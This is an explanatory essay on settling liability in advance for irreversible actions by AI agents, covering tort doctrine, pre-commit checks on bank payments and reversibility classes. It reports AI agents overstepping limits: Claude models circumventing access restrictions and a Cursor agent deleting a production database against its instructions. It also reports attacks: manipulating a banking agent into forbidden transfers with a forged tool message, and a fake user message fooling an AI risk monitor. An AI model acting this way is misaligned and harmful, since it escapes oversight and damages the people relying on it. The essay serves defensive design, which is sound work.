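# What liability arrangements made in advance cannot cover when AI systems take irreversible actions

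## What it means to settle liability before an irreversible act

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reverse, or fully compensate for, within a time that matters to the people affected. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, now take such actions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents deleting databases, advising patients and generating legal documents in live use. Liability, the legal duty to pay for or otherwise remedy a harm, normally applies only after the damage is done. Pre-commit liability design is an attempt to arrange it beforehand. An institution names the parties who will answer for an action, keeps records of who authorised what, sets funds aside for losses, and runs a pre-commit check immediately before the action takes effect. The check blocks the action unless every required condition holds.

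The subject has no settled name or founding text. Several writers addressed parts of it in 2026, each with their own terms. *Right-to-Act* (2026) describes a "pre-action legitimacy gap". Liu (2026), in *LERA*, writes of a missing "judgment root node", a point in a system's design where someone must decide whether the system should act at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "legal interlock" for a device that applies a responsible person's earlier decision to each of an agent's acts before the agent carries it out. *Acting with AI* (2026), which draws on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, proposes that an agent describe any irreversible act and obtain confirmation first. The rest of the material comes from older fields: the economics of tort law, the philosophy of responsibility, and the study of systemic risk, meaning failures that spread through a whole system.

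### A payment that the bank cannot recall

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) works through a constructed case in which an AI agent at a bank proposes a payment of 60 units for a customer. The agent works under a mandate, the authorised statement of what it may do, for whom, within what limits and by what priorities. A shared cap limits total payments to 100 units, of which earlier payments have used 20. Any payment above 50 units needs a human approver's consent. The agent assesses the payment at time 0 and finds it in order, and the bank acts on it at time 10. In between, the bank may withdraw the mandate, a piece of evidence may expire, or another payment may use up the cap.

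Now suppose the money travels over an instant payment system such as FedNow, run by the US Federal Reserve Banks, or RTP, its private counterpart. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*, both settle payments instantly and irrevocably at any hour, with a limit of $10 million per transaction as of September 2025. The bank can ask the recipient to send the money back, but a return would be a new payment. Kurz and colleagues likewise argue that any compensating payment needs its own authority and leaves the original release in the history.

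Commitment is the moment when an action takes effect and nobody can stop it any longer. (Kurz and colleagues use the word for a slightly earlier step, the bank's internal booking of the payment, and call the later attempt to deliver the instruction "dispatch".) Before commitment, the bank can hold the payment, ask the customer a question, or refuse, but afterwards it can only deal with the consequences.

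### Why liability after the fact falls short

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains that liability arises only once an actionable harm has happened. It then relies on some mix of repair, payment and correction. If the bank had sent the 60 units to the wrong account by a method that allowed recall, it could have reversed the entry and restored the customer's balance. With an instant payment, that kind of repair depends on the recipient's goodwill. Correction, meaning a change to how the agent works, protects later customers but doesn't help this one.

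So the arrangement relies almost entirely on money. Money works well if someone can measure the loss, the party who owes it can pay, and it arrives in time. A customer who gets 60 units back the same afternoon may hardly notice the mistake. But if the payment was meant to complete a house purchase by noon, getting the 60 units back at four o'clock does little to make up for losing the house. Cockburn (2026) argues in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that liability after harm is not enough on its own where the stakes are high, partly because the harmed person can rarely establish what happened. Cockburn also asks for remedies beyond damages, including correction, cessation and mandated monitoring. These are sensible for a system that makes the same kind of decision about many people over months, but they do less for the victim of a single completed act.

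*Law at the Speed of AI* draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described machine action so fast and irrevocable that the user lacks the data to intervene before it is over. Wiener concluded that the purpose people give such a machine must be the one they really want. The case for settling liability in advance is similar. If nobody can intervene during the act, people must make any decisions about it beforehand.

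An institution can decide only part of its liability, however. The bank can agree with its software supplier on who bears which loss, buy insurance, and accept in writing that it will refund customers, but it cannot write the law. Kurz and colleagues note that their records attribute authority and conduct, while liability depends on the applicable law and on contract. Porter and colleagues note that a contract creates duties between its parties and only in very limited cases towards anyone else. If the payment harms a stranger who has signed no contract, a court will decide that person's claim by its own rules.

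Naming a party as responsible in advance does not make it legally able to owe money. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) proposes assigning each party's responsibilities before an agent acts, and illustrates this with a phone call that the agent misunderstands. The agent is the "driver" and takes the largest share of responsibility, the user is the approver, and the manufacturer is a contributor. But AI systems are not legal persons, and Porter and colleagues point out that they can neither have legal duties nor be liable. The victim therefore cannot collect the agent's share unless a person or company is liable for it.

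### Liability and accountability do different jobs

Liability compensates the person harmed, and the prospect of having to pay deters carelessness. Accountability, as Bovens (2007) describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, since without it the actor is only supplying information. A published log does not amount to accountability either, because no particular forum has to examine it.

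*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) describes the purpose of accountability as learning, trust, transparency and better future conduct, which goes beyond punishment. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who come forward to answer, from liable parties, who come forward to compensate.

An arrangement can provide compensation but not accountability, or the reverse. Suppose the agent sends the 60 units to a fraudster, and the bank's insurer refunds the customer the next day. The customer has been compensated, but if the bank closes the file without finding out why the agent trusted the fraudster, the mistake remains unexplained and may recur. A company can also investigate thoroughly, publish its findings and dismiss a manager, yet have no money for the people it harmed.

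Kurz and colleagues give a subtler case, in which there may be no loss to compensate. An agent has to resolve an open question about a payment. It can run a fast check, which involves two units of delay for the customer and four of effort for the bank, or seek clarification, which involves six of delay and one of effort. It seeks clarification. In one version, the bank had told it to put the bank's convenience first. In the other, the bank had authorised a customer-first rule, but the instruction was reversed on its way to the agent. The payment goes out at the same time and with valid approval in both versions, so a record of only the amount, time and outcome would be identical. To tell whether the agent did what the bank wanted, a reviewer would also need a record of the priority the bank authorised.

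On Bovens's definition, accountability happens after the fact, when actors explain their conduct to a forum and the forum judges it. He allows that it also has a preventive side. But a check that runs before an AI system commits to an action cannot provide the explanation or the judgment. It can only preserve the evidence and identify the people that the forum will need later.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

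The law has several ways of deciding who must pay, and they fit AI agents unevenly.

Negligence depends on fault. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. People are answerable for harms they could reasonably foresee, a test that is difficult to apply to AI agents because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. It also predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

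Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it for harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm and gives them a reason to take extraordinary care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers (*Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, 2026), and it applies to AI products released from 9 December 2026 (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). But this form of strict liability covers only defective products, and a payment agent that did exactly what its designers intended may have no defect for a claimant to point to.

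Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that if a court treated an AI system like an employee, the company deploying it would be liable for the system's entire share of the fault, and could not avoid this by arguing that the system acted autonomously. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* finds that the doctrine fits AI poorly, because an AI is not a person and so cannot legally be an employee, and because the employer may lack the control that the doctrine assumes. It is therefore an open question whether the bank would be vicariously liable for the agent's own behaviour, though applying the doctrine to a careless approver on the bank's payroll is much more familiar.

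*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a more pragmatic test for allocating liability, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. If culpability were the main criterion, designers and operators could each cite the agent's autonomy to excuse themselves. Under the pragmatic test, liability in the payment case falls fairly clearly on the bank, which controls the release and holds funds.

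### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes a philosophical claim about learning machines that underlies the legal difficulties. Matthias starts from the premise that people are justly responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. He argues that nobody in such cases has enough control to be justly held responsible, so society must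 either give up these machines or face a responsibility gap. Some philosophers disagree. Porter and colleagues report two replies, that senior people such as military commanders do have enough control, and that responsibility traces back to whoever chose to risk deploying the system. The second reply has some force against a bank that deliberately put an agent in charge of payments. Matthias also mentions that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. A pre-commit arrangement can do something similar on a small scale, ensuring that somebody pays even when it is doubtful that anybody deserves blame.

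### Residual failures

A residual failure is a harm, or a break in accountability, that can occur even when every condition of the check held. Here, "held" means only that the check ran as specified at commitment, on the evidence the specification called for, and found every condition true (current authority, approval, cover for losses and so on). The evidence may still have been false and the decision unwise. Liu acknowledges this about her own design, which addresses whether a judgment can stop execution, not whether the judgment is correct.

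A badly built check causes a different kind of failure. Kurz and colleagues ran 144 constructed histories, of which 123 should have ended with the action blocked. A version of the check that relied on conditions at assessment let 23 of those through, while a version that looked again at commitment let none through. The 23 releases were engineering errors with a known fix. Another kind of failure occurs when an employee sends the payment through a manual channel that bypasses the check. In that case nobody has tested the conditions, and the remedy is to close the channel.

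A bank's check can work correctly and still leave a loss uncovered. The bank may pay a forged invoice that passes every verification it requires, or the fund may shrink after the bank has committed the payment. Kurz and colleagues also simulated the shrinking fund. In 56 of 624 orderings of events, the remaining funds could not cover losses that the bank had already taken on, even though the check had correctly admitted them. The researchers chose these scenarios to probe boundaries, so the numbers don't show how often this happens at real banks.

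Whether a failure is residual or fixable depends on how the check is designed. *Right-to-Act* gives the example of a payment with authority but incomplete justification. This is a residual failure if the check tests only authority, policy and risk score, but adding a condition on justification would stop it. Adding conditions cannot eliminate all residual failures, because each new condition needs evidence that can be wrong, and no condition at commitment can govern what happens afterwards. Extra conditions also stop good payments. Kurz and colleagues note that a bank could prevent every invalid commitment by keeping all requests on hold, but its customers would then wait indefinitely.

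An institution that wants its agents to act at all therefore has to work out which questions of liability it can settle in advance, which will remain unsettled however well it builds the check, and what to do about those. All three are easier to work out for the payment than for a published secret, because the sum is known and the bank can hold money against it.

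## Building the check and stating what it guarantees

Kurz and colleagues specify a contract for releasing a payment that an AI agent has proposed. It is a contract in roughly the software sense, a precise statement of what a system must do, and not a legal agreement. The bank may commit the payment only if all nine of the contract's conditions hold at that moment. The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations.

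| Condition | What must hold at commitment | What might block the 60-unit payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bank has confirmed, for this particular act, the institution, the appointed employee and the AI agent | The bank cannot tell which agent sent the request |
| Scope | The act falls within the powers, affected parties, dates and limits in the mandate | The mandate covers suppliers, and the payee is a private individual |
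| Policy | The proposed decision complies with the bank's policy | Policy forbids releases to this payee |
| Support for premises | The facts behind the decision have the evidence they need | Nobody has verified the payee's account |
| Configuration | The model, tools, prompts and rules are the ones the mandate names | The supplier replaced the model overnight |
| Human control | The form of human involvement that the mandate requires is in place | The approver consented before new evidence arrived |
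| No revocation | No withdrawal of the mandate has taken effect | The bank withdrew the mandate an hour ago |
| Recovery capacity | Eligible funds can cover existing and proposed losses in every declared scenario | The only unused insurance excludes this kind of loss |
| Recording | The bank can write a record of the outcome | The record store is offline |

A premise here is a fact the decision relies on, such as the account belonging to the company on the invoice. Verified favourable evidence supports approval, and verified adverse evidence requires refusal. If the evidence is missing, disputed or assumed, the bank has to seek clarification, hold the payment or refer it to someone. Evidence stays labelled with its source and status as it moves between agents and employees, so that one agent does not treat another's assumption as an established fact.

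The condition on human control depends on which of three modes the mandate assigns. In automatic mode, the agent needs no further consent. In monitoring mode, an employee must have the power, information and time to stop the payment. The 60-unit payment is above the threshold of 50, so it falls under approval mode. The approver's consent is a token, a piece of data tied to this act, mandate, policy, configuration and state of the evidence. If any of these changes materially, the approver must consent again. Spending by other customers doesn't cancel the token, because the check recalculates the shared cap separately. Otherwise, each payment the bank made could invalidate every approval still waiting to be used.

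### Counting only the funds that can pay

The recovery condition is the least familiar of the nine. The bank lists scenarios in which payments go wrong, the loss from each payment in each scenario, and the instruments that could cover those losses, such as a reserve fund or an insurance policy. The condition holds if, in every scenario, the instruments can cover each loss in full, with no instrument paying out more than it holds or paying for a loss it isn't eligible to cover.

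In the baseline case, the bank already faces a possible loss of 4 units under stress, and the new payment would add a possible loss of 6. A general fund of 6 can cover either loss, while a restricted fund of 4 can cover only the existing one. Together they cover both losses exactly, with the restricted fund covering the existing loss and the general fund the new one. If the restricted fund instead held 6 and the general fund 4, the total would still equal the 10 units of losses, but the general fund would be 2 units short of covering the new payment's loss, and the 2 units left over in the restricted fund could not be used to make up the difference.

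Kurz and colleagues tested how much this matters across 576 configurations, varying the losses, the size of the funds and the eligibility rules. A rule that pooled all the funds and compared their total with the total losses admitted 69 configurations in which the bank could not have covered its losses. It never rejected one that the bank could have covered, because losses larger than all the funds combined cannot be covered under any rule. Standard algorithms can prevent the wrong admissions by calculating the allocation properly.

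The paper identifies a weak point in even the correct calculation. Suppose an instrument can protect either of two beneficiaries, but the bank must name one before it knows who will suffer the loss. Each scenario passes when the bank tests it alone, but neither choice of beneficiary works for both scenarios. Instruments with such deadlines need a stricter test. The condition also takes the declared scenarios as given, so it does not cover a loss larger than any of them.

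### Checking, booking and recording in one step

Suppose two agents each propose a payment of 40 units when 70 units remain under the cap. Either payment alone would pass a check, but together they total 80. If both checks run before the bank books either payment, the bank exceeds its own limit even though each check was correct for the figures it used.

The contract avoids this by combining the check, the booking and the record in what database engineers call an atomic transition, a step that happens either completely or not at all. No other payment can be processed during it. The bank adds the payment to the running total, adds the payment's possible losses to those that the funds must cover, and writes the outcome record, so the next check uses the new figures. Because the record is part of the same step, the recording system cannot fail just after a payment goes through and leave no record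 of who authorised it.

The booking reserves enough cover but does not fix which fund will pay for which loss. Kurz and colleagues cite a 1986 example from database research, in which a seller guarantees passengers a seat and decides later which seat each one gets. The bank can likewise change the allocations as it admits more payments.

The researchers tested the design with two competing 40-unit proposals. Each proposal is checked and then committed, and these four events can happen in six orders. The researchers combined the orders with four settings for the payment cap and recovery funds, and with disruptions such as a withdrawn authority or a sudden cut in funds, to make 624 sequences. Versions of the check that used current information admitted the right payments in all of them. A version that reused earlier figures for the cap and the funds went wrong in 188, and one that reused the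 entire earlier result went wrong in 362.

Both also failed in 12 of the 24 sequences that had no disruption. These were the sequences in which both checks come before either commitment (four of the six orders) and there is room for only one payment (three of the four settings). Ordinary traffic can therefore cause the error even when nobody withdraws anything.

An indivisible step is simple when one database holds all the figures. A bank that runs payments through several data centres has to coordinate the centres, which takes time and may stop payments when a connection fails. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but do not estimate their size.

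### The 60-unit payment from assessment to commitment

At time 0, the agent assesses the payment. Earlier payments have used 20 units, so this one would bring the total to 80, within the cap of 100. The agent proposes release, and the approver consents.

At time 9, the bank withdraws the mandate, perhaps after noticing unusual activity. The assessment from time 0 still correctly describes conditions at time 0. At time 10, the check runs again on current information, finds that the withdrawal has taken effect, and holds the payment, which it would have released if it had reused the earlier result. The total stays at 20, and the bank reserves no funds for the loss. The record gives a reason and a reference to the evidence for each condition.

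The outcome depends on the order of events, even when they are very close together. Kurz and colleagues tried withdrawals at times 9, 10 and 11. A withdrawal at 10 blocks the payment, because their rule puts withdrawals first when the times are equal. A withdrawal at 11 is too late, and the payment remains valid although the mandate is no longer in force. Someone who later finds that money left the bank after the withdrawal would need to know the order of the two events to tell whether the check had failed.

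The mandate could also stay in force while the cap fills up. If another customer's payment of 30 commits at time 5, the total rises to 50, and the 60-unit payment would take it to 110. The check holds that payment despite the approver's consent, this time because it would exceed the cap.

These cases come from the test of 144 histories mentioned earlier, which combined eight situations with 18 changes, such as expired evidence, an altered configuration or a lost approval. The version that reused old information made 23 wrongful releases and blocked one payment that should have gone through. Rechecking at commitment removed all 24 errors. This is good evidence that the fault can be fixed, but weaker evidence that the contract is right. The research team wrote both the check and the standard for judging it from one specification, so a mistake in the specification would appear in both.

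Holding a payment still leaves a customer waiting, so the contract requires the bank to name someone responsible for each held payment and a replacement for that person. The bank must also specify a permitted next step and set deadlines for reviewing the case and updating the customer. A missed deadline sends the case to someone more senior but never authorizes the payment.

### Why a good score can't outweigh a failed condition

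Many automated systems decide by adding up a score instead of requiring every condition to be met. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) argues against this for actions with serious consequences. The paper's "Right-to-Act" rule is non-compensatory, meaning no number of satisfied conditions can make up for a failed one.

Lavi's example is an online platform whose AI proposes to suspend an account. The account has repeated automated flags, resembles known malicious accounts and has a suspicious history, and the model is highly confident. The score passes the threshold, so the platform suspends the user, although nobody has verified the context. The same signals could come from a hacked device or a group of people making false reports. If verification is required, the platform has to escalate the case or ask for more information, however high the score. Lavi treats either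 response as a legitimate result, while many systems would log it as a failure to act.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out exactly when the two approaches differ, using weights and a threshold that a software vendor published as an example. Applied to the payment, the weights might be 0.45 for a withdrawn mandate, 0.30 for an unverified payee and 0.25 for an out-of-date approval, with the bank refusing any payment that scores 0.6 or more. The bank would then send a payment with a withdrawn mandate, which scores 0.45, and one with both an unverified payee and an out-of-date approval, which scores 0.55. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop both payments but still allow one whose only fault is an out-of-date approval, which scores 0.25. At a threshold of 0.25, the bank would refuse a payment with any one of the faults.

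Zabolotnii proves the general rule that if each signal is either present or absent, all the weights are positive, and each signal sometimes appears alone, then the score and the "and" rule agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Lavi's theorem is looser. It states that no choice of weights can guarantee a required condition unless the scoring system becomes a set of hard constraints, but its proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without the failed one, which a strict enough threshold prevents. The two results are still consistent in substance, because a score with such a threshold no longer trades one condition against another.

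To test the rules, Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half were harmless, and half contained a fault, such as a disguised password or a path leading outside the permitted folder. Of the 63 faulty cases that called for an outright block, the score with the vendor's settings admitted 56, while the "and" rule admitted none. A score tuned with hindsight matched the "and" rule.

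Both rules did much worse on faults that their designer hadn't thought of. Zabolotnii had an AI model from another company write 124 new cases without seeing the check. Among the cases that the detectors were meant to catch, the "and" rule and the tuned score admitted the same 16 of 62 faulty changes. Neither rule can act on a fault that no detector picks up. For the bank, requiring every condition stops a good result on one from excusing a failure on another, but it can't catch a failure that none of the conditions cover.

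Hard conditions have other advantages. In Zabolotnii's scheme, an unknown result counts as a failure, so a broken detector blocks the action. The bank also learns which condition failed, whereas a total of 0.7 could have several causes. And scores from a language model can be manipulated. Zabolotnii cites a research system that paused any action an AI monitor rated 3 or higher out of 10 for risk. The system's developers wrote a fake message from the user, which lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. The rating fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs.

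Blocking an action can also do harm. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and denied services. A hospital that blocks a drug order whenever one record is out of date will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to decide which conditions justify a veto.

### Trying to talk an agent past the check

Researchers have also tested simpler checks against people who were trying to get money out. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for authorising an agent's tool calls one at a time. Tool calls are structured requests for software to do something, such as transfer funds. The passport is a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call runs, software called a hook pauses it and checks it against the passport and the relevant policy. No AI model takes part in the decision, and the hook blocks the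 call if the passport is invalid or the policy is missing. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers it shouldn't. The contest produced 4,437 authorisation decisions over 1,151 sessions. At the easiest level, with a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

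The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the hardest level gave the agent no permission to make payments and a limit of $0. A working check would have refused every transfer, whatever anyone said to the agent. Participants also chose which levels to attempt. Uchibeke accepts the main point in a later paper, describing the zero at that level as structural.

The later paper, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), has a much better design. In a simulated bank, 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, faced 4,371 attacks from the contest. Each model ran with and without the check, and everything else stayed the same. The informative results come from the three middle levels, where the policy allowed payments to some recipients and not others. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. With it, none of 69,297 runs did. The check was not simply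 refusing every payment, since 25,370 of those runs included a successful payment to a permitted recipient.

The paper puts an upper bound of 0.38% per contest session on the true failure rate. It uses sessions because the runs are far from independent. All 140 bad transfers came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and one person's session accounted for 67 of them.

The check works because it compares the actual recipient with the permitted list and ignores the conversation. In one kind of attack, some participants wrote a message that looked like output from the bank's own verification tool, stating that it had approved the recipient. This produced 111 forbidden transfers across seven models when the models saw the whole conversation and had no check, but none when the check was in place.

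Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfer at the middle levels even without the check, so a bank could reasonably ask whether choosing a good model would be enough. Uchibeke replies that some attackers would try harder than those competing for a $6,500 prize pool, and that a bank can't know in advance how well its chosen model will resist new attacks. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and discloses this as a conflict of interest. The data are public, so others can recount the transfers.

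All 25,370 successful payments followed a message from someone trying to manipulate the agent. The check ensured that the money went to recipients on its permitted list, but that doesn't establish that the payments had a genuine purpose. The experiment didn't test whether paying someone on the list was a good idea.

The passport specification also evaluates each tool call separately. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of small transfers, each within its limit, could add up to something the policy would forbid. The contract of Kurz and colleagues keeps a running total, which deals with this for payments under a shared cap.

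### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Kurz and colleagues state their contract's guarantee as a formal proposition. When its assumptions hold, every payment the bank commits has current authority and an outcome record, and a withdrawal that takes effect before commitment prevents any release under that mandate. Total payments stay within the cap, and the bank can still cover every loss it has taken on, in each scenario it has declared.

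The assumptions are as follows:

- Every act under the contract passes through the check.
- All commitments and withdrawals fall into a single order that agrees with real time, and every check reads the same authoritative information.
- The check, the booking and the record form one indivisible step.
- For the cap: it does not change, payments start out within it, and no payment has a negative amount.
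- For the recovery funds: they are sufficient at the start, the losses, funds and eligibility rules do not change, admitted losses stay on the books, and the bank may rearrange which fund covers which loss.

The proof considers the payments one at a time, in order. Each check includes all earlier commitments and withdrawals, so it doesn't count authority that has already been used or withdrawn. If the total was within the cap before a payment, it is within the cap afterwards, because the check tested the new total. The funds also remain sufficient, because the check admits a payment only after finding an allocation that covers the old and new losses together. Repeating this argument for each payment extends the guarantee to any number of payments.

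The proof does not depend on how the agent arrived at its proposal, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is confused or an attacker has manipulated it. But the guarantee covers only authority, limits and records. A payment may still be unwise, rest on false evidence or follow an instruction that was garbled before it reached the agent.

Some of the assumptions are hard to meet. Caps and funds change. Besides the shrinking fund mentioned earlier, the 624 sequences included cuts to the payment cap, and in 56 sequences such a cut left the bank with more committed payments than the cap allowed. The assumption of a single order also excludes the common situation in which head office withdraws a mandate and a distant system receives the update two seconds later. A bank can shorten that delay with better engineering, but the proposition does not cover a payment that commits during it.

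### Acts that never reach the check

The first assumption matters most, because an act that avoids the check escapes all nine conditions. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents and argues that neither a prompt nor a model's training can meet it. Telling the agent to seek permission makes unauthorised acts rarer, but the agent still decides whether to comply, so enforcement needs a separate component that can refuse the call.

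Designers of such components say that their guarantees depend on this. *From Policy to Commit* (Jones, 2026) limits its claim for a similar device to "a correctly implemented gate". Uchibeke assumes that the software running the agent always calls the hook, and notes that nobody can prove this from the authorisation algorithm alone.

There is recent evidence that agents do look for other routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions by its Claude models, some of them on real websites. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026),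 the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and none of these cases involved a bank's payment check. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an agent will use the approved route just because one exists.

Where the bank places the check therefore matters as much as what it tests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a check's position determines which operations it can monitor and which effects it can block. A check on the agent's payment tool receives requests to that tool. If the agent can also open a browser and log in to the bank's payment website, payments made there bypass the check. The survey describes a system for a related problem, ZTAC, which identifies exactly which object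 a request refers to and then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. For a payment, this would mean checking the account that will receive the money, not just the name in the request.

The most direct protection is to give only the check the credentials for releasing money, so that an agent that bypasses the check still cannot release any. Secrets are harder to protect this way, because an agent that has read one can disclose it through any channel that carries text.

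## Locating the point after which an act cannot be undone

An agent that had to satisfy nine conditions and get a person's consent before every act would be of little use. An institution therefore has to choose which acts get the full check, based largely on whether anyone could correct a mistake afterwards. It also has to know when each act becomes final, because a check after that point cannot prevent an irreversible mistake.

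### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the tools that AI agents call into five classes. The examples in the third column are simplified.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading a database record | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
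| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without explicit authorisation |

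*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea of compensation to the "saga", a 1987 design for long database transactions. It defines a compensable act as one that has no exact inverse but can be followed by another act that leaves things in an acceptable state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The recipient has then read two messages instead of none, which is usually tolerable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible.

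Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. People tend to forget the third. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account and emails the customer about it, a backup can restore the account, but the customer has still read the email and may have opened an account elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects in that environment, but that party has no control over what the customer does next.

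The classes also set no deadline for recovery. If a repair takes a week and the people affected needed it within a day, the act was irreversible for them, even if it formally belongs in R3.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

Two careful people can put the same tool in different classes. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own draft labels for 481 tools with labels derived from the tools' published safety hints, and 118 differed. Under a rule that requires approval from R2 upwards, the agent needed approval under one set of labels but not the other in 61 cases. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help and matched the draft label in only 75 of 148 ratings, mostly choosing a higher class when he disagreed. The review shows how much the labels depend on assumptions, such as whether to count a notification that a tool sends as a side effect. It doesn't show which labels are right,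 because Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved the assistant's suggestions in batches.

Even when each act is labelled correctly on its own, the labels can be wrong for the sequence. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and a web request may look just as harmless, but an agent that does both can send the file's contents out in the request. Once an agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore changes the label to R4 on any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack, including 29 runs in which they could link the attacker's success to a particular action. The rule would have stopped the agent for approval at that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have done so in 18. The 11 additional stops all came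 from treating web requests as possible leaks. The same problem can arise across several agents working together, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for testing combined actions at the level of the whole system.

Undoing an act can itself cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the mistake and the other writer's work. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve. So a recovery that restores the starting state exactly may have destroyed later work.

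The most expensive error is to rely on a backup that the same act can destroy.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of the company's database to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a login credential mismatch. To fix the mismatch, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups, so both were lost.

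Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands, but nothing on this route enforced them.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

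The deletion could be undone. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reports that the data was back by Sunday. Crane said that restoring it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as "apparently in full". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

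The same deletion would have been classified differently depending on who was classifying it and how the agent carried it out. Users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and users could not reverse it. Railway's staff could reverse it from the disaster backups, but a customer reading the documentation would have learned only that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The recovery came on Sunday, too late for a rental company with customers queuing at the counter on Saturday.

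Data lost in other ways may not be recoverable by the same means. Another Railway customer lost data to a command run inside the database. A reply in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes, and this customer's volume had not been deleted.

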